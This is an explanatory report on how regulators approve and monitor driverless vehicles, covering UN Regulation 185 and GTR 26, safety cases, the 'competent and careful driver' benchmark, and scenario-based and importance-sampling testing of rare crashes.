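# How regulators check driverless vehicles after deployment: rare situations, failing sensors and computers, and safe stopping without a driver

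## What changes for a regulator when a car has no driver

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself with nobody, aboard or elsewhere, ready to take over the driving. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive it. The best-known use is the robotaxi, a taxi that passengers order through a phone app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, sells more than 500,000 robotaxi rides a week in 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).

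Traditionally, vehicle rules covered the machine (brakes, lights, tyres, crash structure), while driver licensing and traffic law covered the person. A driverless vehicle does its own driving, so a vehicle regulator now has to judge driving as well as machinery. Many older rules also assume a human driver. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from its standards on gear displays and on windscreen wiping and defrosting. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that such vehicles have no driver who needs to see the gear position or look through the glass.

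Dropping a wiper requirement is easy. Finding a substitute for everything else the driver did is the harder job.

### One braking decision

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead.

A driverless car usually senses its surroundings with some mix of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Dirt on a lens, low sun or heavy rain degrades the readings. A human driver who can't see well squints, runs the wipers and slows down, often before any hazard appears. Without a driver, the software has to detect the poor view from the readings themselves, which can be difficult because a blocked sensor and an empty road may produce similar data.

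Next, detection software groups the readings into objects and gives each one a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "parked vehicle". If a van half hides a person, the sensors pick up only a partial outline, which the software may discard as noise or merge with the van. A driver supervising the car would see the person and brake. Drivers also tend to brake for things they cannot identify, but an ADS does so only if its engineers designed it to.

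Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Human drivers know from experience that a child usually follows a ball into the road, and that a man staring at his phone may not stop at the kerb. An ADS relies on its code and the patterns in its training data, so its estimates are likely to be poorest for behaviour that its developers seldom saw.

The planning software uses those estimates to compute a path and a speed. It may have to balance the need to brake hard against the risk of being hit by a lorry close behind, or the need to swerve against the risk of hitting a cyclist alongside. Human drivers resolve such conflicts all the time, including unusual ones, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

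The brake command comes last and travels over the car's internal network to the brakes. A driver whose pedal goes soft can press harder or pull the parking brake. Without a driver, the ADS has to measure whether the car is slowing, and it needs a second way to brake in case the first fails.

A delay at any step between sensing and braking lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second, and with firm braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared) it needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes engage. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, it stops about two metres short. If slow detection stretches the delay to 0.8 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at roughly 30 km/h.

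Existing brake rules cover only the last step in this chain, so a car could pass its brake test and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keep the stopping-distance requirements. According to Covington, the agency said the standard does not address whether the brakes "are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario", which it called an independent question of automated driving system performance.

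In May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the automated driving system of Avride, a developer operating in Texas, after a series of crashes. Each crash involved how well the system changed lanes, responded to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or responded to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. A stopping-distance test would not have exposed problems with these tasks, which depend on detection, prediction and planning.

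### Levels, limits and the stop at the end

Most regulators take their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard also known as J3016. SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers, prepared it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, whose own version is technically equivalent.

The standard's central concept is the dynamic driving task, which includes all the real-time operational and tactical work of driving in traffic, such as steering, braking and changing lanes, but not strategic work such as choosing a destination (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2018). An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. One ODD might cover the mapped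 streets of a single city in dry weather, and another might add motorways and rain.

SAE's six levels run from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation. Regulators can most usefully distinguish them by what the human still has to do. Up to Level 2, the car assists and a driver must supervise it continuously, which people do badly. Covington notes that in March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems and blamed drivers who had relied on them too heavily.

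At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), and a person in the car must take over on request. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists that person's duties: to be receptive to a request or an evident vehicle failure, to respond in time, and to decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe state. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has these duties. Level 4 systems work within an ODD, while Level 5 systems would work anywhere. The driverless services now on the road are Level 4. Their operators employ remote assistance staff, who send information or advice while the ADS keeps driving.

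Fallback is the response when the ADS can no longer drive normally. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy, treats driving and fallback as separate functions and warns that a system capable of one may not be capable of the other. At Level 3, a maker can leave fallback to the person in the seat, but a driverless vehicle has to perform it alone, possibly using the sensor or computer that has just failed.

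A fallback ends in a stopped state, which SAE named the minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives its purpose as reducing the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". Newer UN texts use "mitigated risk condition" (MRC). Draft UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on and perhaps the hazard lights flashing, reached in a way that depends on the situation and the system's capabilities. "Mitigated" is the better adjective because a car stopped in a live motorway lane meets that description but is still in danger.

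### Two ways of letting a car onto the road

Europe uses type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets out the procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so manufacturers can work to one common set of rules (European Commission, 2025).

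The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and no federal official has to agree before the sale. After the sale, NHTSA can investigate defects and require a recall. In a 2025 proposal for a voluntary oversight programme, which it withdrew in June 2026, NHTSA acknowledged that makers may already deploy ADS vehicles on public roads if they comply with those standards and with state law. The standards do not test how an ADS drives, so a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can enter driverless service without any federal assessment of how it drives. A car without them needs an exemption. Zoox, which builds such a vehicle, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA had not decided by mid-2026.

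Under type approval, the authority has more leverage because it can refuse to approve a vehicle. It doesn't necessarily know more about the ADS, since much of what an examiner learns comes from the maker's own files and tests.

Several bodies oversee driverless cars in the United States. NHTSA regulates the safety design and performance of vehicles. The states license drivers, register cars, write traffic law and decide who may operate on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission authorises companies to carry passengers in them. The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. After the two Level 2 crashes, it urged NHTSA to write safety regulations for Level 2 systems, but months later NHTSA had not replied.

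The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, adopted its first global rules for ADSs in June 2026. It serves type-approval countries through a 1958 agreement. A 1998 agreement covers countries with or without type approval, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), once WP.29 votes for a technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

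### Where driverless services run now

Waymo is the best-documented operator. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and that the total was growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. Much of the traffic is in California, where *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, using Public Utilities Commission data. Nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, according to the same article, so on those miles nobody is in the car to report what it did.

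Fleet size is less certain, because Waymo does not publish a breakdown. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, repeats Bloomberg's estimates by city. The largest are over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. The minimum estimates for the cities add up to about 3,600 cars.

The Chinese numbers are harder to interpret because companies often count cars that still have a safety driver. DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%* reports that Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, but does not give the driverless share. That month the company also began driverless passenger tests in Croatia. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is present in 30 cities, drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter and has a driverless commercial service in Dubai. Apollo Go is still testing in London. Goldman Sachs put the world's commercial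 robotaxi fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). Waymo and Pony.ai together now have close to that many.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

Growth on this scale exposes problems that testing missed. A situation that arises once in ten million miles has about a one-in-ten chance of occurring during a test programme of one million miles, but a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will encounter it about five times every quarter. Regulators call such situations edge cases. Many are unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, which makes them hard to list in advance. A software flaw can also endanger more people than one driver's bad habit, because it is present in every car that runs the same version.

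Roads also change as cities dig them up, repaint them and reroute them, and operators keep moving into new places. Waymo went from a couple of markets in May 2024 to 15 in late 2026, each with its own junctions, weather and driving customs. A company may also have to withdraw a service because of problems on the road, whatever evidence supported it before launch. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that in November 2026 Waymo announced it was taking its cars off all US freeways after a number of traffic incidents, though the company would continue testing there with trained specialists.

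Makers need to update an ADS after approval so that they can fix flaws in its software. But a change that fixes hesitation at one kind of junction can alter behaviour at another, and the version an examiner studied may soon be out of use. An authority could insist on approving every update, but known faults would then stay on the road during each review. It could instead examine how the company develops and checks its software, and then monitor the results. The UN rules lean towards the second approach, relying more on the maker's safety management, its structured argument for safety and its monitoring of the fleet than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

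Approval can still keep a plainly incompetent system off the road, and it makes a company assemble its evidence before anyone gets hurt. But the regulator's work continues for as long as the fleet operates. The regulator must first decide what the company has to prove, and to whom. It then examines how the company tested rare situations, and what the car does when a sensor, a computer, the brakes or the power supply fails. It assesses where and how an empty car stops when it cannot continue, and whether remote staff and emergency crews can deal with one stranded car or with hundreds at once. Once the service is running, the regulator collects reports of crashes and failures and decides whether they show that the fleet is safe enough. When the reports point to a defect, the regulator investigates, has the company repair it, and checks on the road that the repair worked.

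## What a driverless fleet has to prove, and to whom

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in Geneva voted for two sets of rules on what a company must prove about its automated driving system (ADS). They are UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the two sets are identical. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation No. 185, all in favour, and 13 countries voted for GTR 26.

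Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise one another's approvals, but GTR 26 provides no such recognition and has no legal force in a country until its government writes it into national law. In Canada, that will probably mean new or amended motor vehicle safety standards, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Canada's transport ministry consulted the public in spring 2026, asking among other things whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks that the draft had not addressed.

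Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, but not systems that only assist a driver (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The June meeting also passed 92 amendments that adapt older UN regulations to automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

### When the rules take effect

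Published dates for when the new rules enter into force conflict. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the new regulation would enter into force in roughly one month, while Bennett Jones says GTR 26 will do so about one month after formal notification.

The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months, the draft will be adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, also told the news agency AFP after the vote that he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

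Each party must then bring the regulation into its own law. The European Union does this by publishing the text in its Official Journal, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains. Until January, no company can hold an approval under Regulation 185, and the robotaxis already carrying passengers run under national, state or EU rules.

### What the company must show

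Under the UN rules, much of what a company has to prove concerns its own organisation. It must have a safety management system, which is the set of people, procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risk. The system settles, for instance, who may release a new software version, who can take the fleet off the road, and how a remote assistant's report of odd behaviour reaches the engineers. According to UN News (2026), auditors must examine this system, and it has to cover the whole life of the automated driving system.

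If an update makes cars hesitate at junctions, an assessor can ask for the records and see who noticed the problem, how the company tested the fix and who approved its release. Such an audit can't rule out an unsafe car, because engineers at a well-run company can follow every procedure and still misjudge a hazard.

Some governments want to extend the approach to artificial intelligence. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", which would govern how a company gathers data, develops and checks its models, and controls changes to them. The proposal aims, among other things, to avoid product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That would save authorities a lot of work, but they would rely more on the company's internal checks.

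GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists three kinds of testing that the car itself has to go through: virtual, track and real-world. A simulation can run thousands of versions of a dangerous situation without hurting anyone, but its results are only as accurate as its models of sensors, brakes and people. Track tests use the real car, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, but each run takes time and the surroundings are artificial. Driving on public roads tests the car in real traffic, but emergencies there are very rare. Companies therefore need all three, and must also show that their simulation tools are credible, for example by running the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on the track and comparing the results.

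The duties continue after launch. The company has to monitor the fleet, report on its performance and fit each vehicle with a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

### How a safety case works

The company collects its evidence in a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a documented set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim is something the company says is true of its system. The evidence is what the company measured or observed, and the argument is its reasoning for why that evidence is enough to establish the claim.

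In an invented example, a company claims that its car, travelling at 50 km/h anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD), will stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. It argues that the ADS starts to brake within 0.4 seconds and that the brakes then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, so the car stops in a little over 19 metres. Its evidence is many simulated runs for the reaction time and a series of track tests for the braking.

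The arithmetic is right, so an assessor would next check whether the evidence was gathered under the conditions the claim covers. Suppose the company did its track tests on dry tarmac, but the ODD includes rain. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 5 metres per second squared. The car would then need about 25 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at roughly 25 km/h. The flaw is in the argument, which uses valid dry-road results to support a claim about wet roads.

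The company could fix the case by making the car slow to 40 km/h in rain, so that it would stop in about 17 metres. It could instead take rain out of the ODD, or test the brakes on a wet track and show that they work better than the assessor feared.

The assessor would also want to know where the 0.4 seconds came from. If the simulator modelled a clean lens in good light, the real car may react later at dusk or with dirt on the camera. A delay of 0.45 seconds would use up the full 20 metres even on a dry road.

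The type-approval authority does this review under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may do it under GTR 26, depending on the country. Either way, the company chooses the claims and produces most of the evidence. An assessor can find a gap in the written argument, but a hazard that nobody at the company thought of will not appear in the case. To find such omissions, an assessor must know how these systems fail, and authorities may struggle to hire enough people with that knowledge.

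The argument in the example separates detection from braking, so an assessor can examine each in turn. That is harder with the "end-to-end" systems some developers now use, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the street to deciding how to drive. In an October 2026 paper on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said it is difficult to see how such a model makes decisions, to reproduce its results or to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that countries first identify the issues and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

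Other models, called vision-language-action models, also take instructions from people. A passenger who tells the car to hurry creates a hazard that a conventional automated driving system does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable argument templates for these models and applies them to one, SimLingo. The templates can help a company remember to address a type of hazard, but the company still has to supply the evidence.

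A developer may also sell its ADS to several carmakers, which makes it harder to decide who has to prove what. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered letting an ADS be approved as a separate unit, as tyres and lamps already are. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their October 2026 paper lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits. It also lists the risks that the two companies might withhold information, that the requirements are difficult to divide between them, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The braking example shows why the requirements are difficult to divide, since the developer controls the reaction time and the carmaker supplies the brakes.

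### The competent and careful driver

As a general standard, the UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". That is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also vague, because this driver is hypothetical and a laboratory can't measure their performance.

Draft UN guidance on GlobalAutoRegs uses the careful driver as a general point of comparison. It does not assume that any one method of comparison is better and lets the manufacturer choose, but the manufacturer has to explain how it applies the idea and allow for national differences. A British proposal of May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, named two possible methods, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

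The choice can decide whether a system passes. In the street example from the previous section, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. A reference-driver method might model an attentive human who needs one second to react. That driver would hit the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. An ADS that reacts in 0.8 seconds would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, so it would beat the reference driver and pass.

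In a behaviour-based method, assessors might look at what a careful person does before anyone steps out. A driver who sees a parked van hiding the pavement may slow to 30 km/h, and could then stop in about 13 metres even if they took one second to react. An ADS that drives past the van at 50 km/h would fail this second comparison, however quickly it brakes. The comparison is the more demanding of the two here and closer to what most people mean by careful driving, but it is harder to turn into a test because assessors have to agree on when a careful driver slows down and by how much.

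Countries also have not fully settled whom the careful driver must look out for. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft regulation already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require an ADS to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a meeting in July 2026.

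The working party has submitted guidance on all this for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). That is more than a month after Regulation 185 should enter into force. The guidance is meant to explain the existing requirements without adding obligations, so a company could depart from an example in it and still comply. The first authorities to assess a safety case will have to rely largely on their own reading of the rules. Experts set up a series of workshops to compare readings, and the first was held on 15 October 2026.

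### How the main jurisdictions differ

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, national approval authorities, or the technical services they appoint, assess the automated driving system against a detailed annex of specifications. A 2026 amendment added a separate annex for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. EU law can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU rules, so UN Regulation 185 may give manufacturers a second route to the EU market.

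Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must judge that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it as self-driving. Ordinary vehicle approval does not include this decision. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. If no one in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is nearly the same wording as the UN benchmark.

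China is writing its own national regulation. In January 2026 its delegate told the UN working party that the text followed the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions to suit China's regulatory system. A company with a safety case for Regulation 185 may therefore have more to prove in China.

The US federal government requires much less before launch, since makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can check a certification afterwards, as in its September 2026 audit of the certification of Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab. Even a clean audit would reveal little about how the car behaves in traffic, because the federal standards don't cover that.

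NHTSA is also considering voluntary guidance on safety cases and safety management systems. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket, a public file for comments, on topics for its updated advice to ADS companies. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, including ones on both subjects, remote assistance, work zones and what to consider before driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it. The agency plans to publish draft chapters one at a time and combine them later. Companies would not be legally required to follow the finished guidance, but a court or state regulator might ask a company why it hadn't.

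California fills part of the gap by granting permission in stages. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy. The rules of April 2026 also cover minimum test mileages and a safety case. A mileage minimum is easy to check, but it measures how much a company has tested, not how well the car drove. Fifty thousand miles on wide, dry suburban roads would be weak evidence for a service in central San Francisco, and an assessor reading the safety case should notice the difference.

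### Should there be a numerical pass mark?

The UN drafters chose a safety case approach over one overall number that every ADS must reach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the draft GTR's approach with a "single, bright-line performance metric". The main dispute about the rules is whether that choice was wise.

A numerical standard would make it easier for two authorities to reach the same answer, which matters a good deal where countries recognise one another's approvals. If one authority interprets "competent and careful" more leniently than another, companies have a reason to apply to the lenient one. In January 2026, a Swiss delegate asked whether the regulation's provision on the competencies of approval authorities would apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British delegate replied that it would apply only to the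 authority granting the approval. Receiving countries therefore rely on that authority's judgement.

Gaps in Regulation 185 also make consistent judgement harder. In September 2026 the United Kingdom circulated a paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, which said that some requirements have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The paper put forward several options, from aligning the assessment section with the rest of the regulation to removing it. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, each authority has to devise its own check, and these checks could easily differ.

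One objection to a single number is that it would have to suit both a lorry on a motorway and a small shuttle on city streets, which face different dangers. Engineers also tend to tune a system to any test they know in advance, so a car might brake perfectly for the official dummy at the official speed but badly when a child runs out from a different angle. A limit on deaths or serious injuries per mile avoids this tuning problem, but such events are so rare that a new system cannot drive enough miles before launch to show that it meets the limit.

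Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". The motoring federation FIA was more guarded. It welcomed the rules, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, as the start of an evolving framework rather than as definitive validation of the technology.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a good safety case contains many numbers. The invented company above committed itself to a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared. An authority can hold it to those figures in later tests and in data from the fleet. The UN approach lacks a common set of figures, so a regulator may find it hard to compare one company's claims with another's. Common measures for particular tasks, with limits that depend on the ODD, would make this easier without requiring anyone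 to sum up safety in one number.

To make the UN regulation, GTR 26, binding on American makers, NHTSA would probably have to replace at least some of its general language with tests that have a measurable result. Federal law requires NHTSA's vehicle standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Makers certify their own vehicles, so they need standards objective enough to let them determine whether a vehicle complies. It would be difficult to certify on that basis that a vehicle is "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver". When NHTSA sought comments on the draft GTR in January 2026, it asked whether the requirements and test procedures were technologically feasible and whether they conflicted with existing federal standards.

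## Testing situations that are rare on the road

A safety case has to cover situations that a fleet may meet only once in ten million miles. No company can wait for them to happen on public roads before launch, so engineers simulate them in software or stage them on a test track, a method called scenario-based testing. A scenario describes a traffic situation without reference to any particular car's design, such as a vehicle moving across from the next lane or a child running out between parked cars. Scenario tests normally leave the car's own parts intact. Deliberately breaking a part to test the car's response is called fault injection.

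### From a stretch of road to a test

Engineers start from the operational design domain (ODD) because it determines which situations they need to test. A service that runs only on city streets in daylight needs scenarios with roundabouts and parked vans, but none with motorway slip roads.

Test scenarios come from crash records, driving logs and specialists' analysis. Crash records show which situations have already hurt people, but they often leave out the seconds before the impact. Logs from cars on the road include those seconds and show how common each situation is, but only for the conditions the cars drive in. A fleet in Phoenix, for example, will record little snow. Specialists fill some of the gaps by working out what could go wrong, though they usually don't know how often it would happen.

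*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) names four existing scenario databases: SafetyPool, StreetWise, ADScene and Scenario.center. Organisations tend to collect scenarios from one region or country and store them in their own format. SUNRISE, an EU research project, developed a common layer that lets users search several databases at once. A later project, SYNERGIES, is working on measures of how well the search results cover a given ODD.

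A company can reach full coverage by testing every type of scenario in a database and still not know how its vehicles respond to horses on the road, if the database has none. It can use its driving logs to estimate how often its vehicles will meet new types of event. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet logs 100,000 unusual events and 50 of them are the only one of their type, about one in 2,000 later unusual events will be of a type not yet logged. The estimate holds only while the fleet keeps driving in the same places.

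Next, engineers describe each scenario with numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out a method an outside body could use to test a driverless car. They describe a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane in front of the driverless car, with two parameters, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to change lanes. Two parameters are enough because they assume that the other car holds a constant speed.

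Engineers then choose values for the parameters and run the resulting cases, most of them in simulation and a sample on a track. Driving on public roads supplements both. How engineers judge a run depends on the rule being tested. Op den Camp and de Gelder take examples from UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping. It specifies a number for the distance to the vehicle ahead, so each run passes or fails. It also forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the company must first argue which collisions those are. A third clause requires the system to aim for steady motion within its lane but doesn't define how to measure steadiness, so an authority can do little more than read the test reports and repeat a few tests.

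### Ten trillion combinations

With two parameters, engineers can cover the range of possible cut-ins fairly densely. Real situations involve many more, such as the grip of the road, the height of the sun, the rain, and the speed and size of nearby road users. Ten parameters with 20 values each give about ten trillion (20¹⁰) combinations. A computer running a thousand simulations per second would need more than 300 years to cover them all for a single scenario.

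Engineers can test only a small fraction of the possible situations. To try out their method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They sorted the possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake, compared with how hard people brake in real cut-ins. They dropped the trivial cases and those that required harder braking than any human achieved in the data, and sampled most densely among the dangerous cases in between. That left 36 cut-in cases, and they ran each one three times.

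Thirty-six cases can represent the whole range only if the car behaves alike in similar situations. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they count a narrower range of cases as similar when the cases are harder. This assumption is reasonable for brakes but riskier for software. Later in the same trial, the car got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another vehicle entered at one particular position relative to it, which a grid of test cases could easily have missed.

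A set of dangerous cases also does not show how often they occur. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the risk in a single situation from the average risk that a system poses to society. To calculate the average risk, Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by its severity, then add the results across the ODD.

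Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car cuts in on a robotaxi once every 50 miles, and that the robotaxi crashes in one of every million cut-ins. It meets a wrong-way driver once every ten million miles and crashes in one of every five such encounters. Each situation then causes one crash per 50 million miles. The wrong-way crashes would be much more severe, but a company that tested only for them would overlook half of these crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a programme that tested only unusual situations would miss most of those crashes.

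### Estimating the chance of a very rare crash

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. The relative error of this estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 crashes. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a crash, getting 100 crashes takes about 100 million runs.

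Importance sampling reduces the work. Engineers make the simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic, and then correct for having done so:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × c(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, xᵢ is the traffic in run i, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The term p(x) is the probability of traffic x on a real road, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. If the simulation makes a sequence of events 500 times as likely as it is on a real road, a crash that follows from it counts as 1/500 of a crash.

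Suppose the altered traffic produces a crash once in 100 runs instead of once in a million, and every crash has the same weight. That weight must then be 0.0001. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, which again gives an error of about 10%. Multiplying 100 crashes by 0.0001 and dividing by 10,000 runs gives a crash rate of one in a million, the same as the earlier estimate, with one ten-thousandth as many runs.

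Real weights vary, which makes the saving smaller. If one crash among the hundred has a weight a thousand times larger than each of the others, that run makes up about nine-tenths of the estimate, and another 10,000 runs might give a very different answer. Liu and colleagues therefore alter only one vehicle at a time. At each risky moment, their program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. To find that vehicle, the program uses a model of a human driver in place of the system under test. If the system has a weakness that no human shares, the altered traffic may seldom expose it.

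The larger source of error is p(x), the assumed distribution of real traffic. If drivers in some city run red lights ten times as often as the model assumes, every crash that begins with a red-light runner gets a weight ten times too small, and the estimate understates those crashes tenfold. More runs don't correct this error and only make the wrong figure look more precise. Small errors also compound, because the probability of a manoeuvre is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the model understates each of 20 successive steps by 5%, it puts the manoeuvre at about a third of its true frequency. If the model gives a behaviour zero probability, such as reversing along a slip road, the estimate leaves out all crashes from that behaviour.

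### An outside test of driving software

Liu and colleagues tried their method on Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. They used no knowledge of its code. The ODD was city driving at up to 30 mph, in daylight and without rain.

The first part of the trial resembled a driving test. The software had to handle 14 basic tasks in simulation, and a single collision meant failing the task. Liu and colleagues report that it passed six. It collided in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing, and in 71% of runs with an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane. It also failed unprotected left turns, but collided in fewer than 3% of those runs, so a regulator who saw only pass or fail results would miss a large difference in skill. The software also drove poorly in some of the tasks it passed. It over-reacted to cut-ins in 81% of cases,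 and braking harder or earlier than the drivers behind expect may cause rear-end collisions.

For the other part, the team simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, with traffic altered by importance sampling. Over about 3,500 laps, the software had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles.

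That figure is very weak evidence about Waymo or any other commercial operator, because Autoware.Universe is a research platform. It also covers only part of the driving system. The team skipped perception and gave the software the true position of every object, so the crashes came from decisions it made with perfect information. The tests are also older than the paper. In May 2025, a first version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, already described the 3,500 laps.

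Another paper from the same group, *TeraSim* (2025), gives a different ratio for the same driving software. It reports 4.16 crashes per thousand miles over about 6,000 simulated trips, or about 2,000 times the human rate. The software's crash rate is only 38% higher than in the later study, so most of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark, which is 1.86 crashes per million miles in *TeraSim* and 3.00 in the later study. A regulator comparing two companies' claims about how much safer their vehicles are than human drivers would need to know which drivers and roads were used for comparison, and what counted as a crash.

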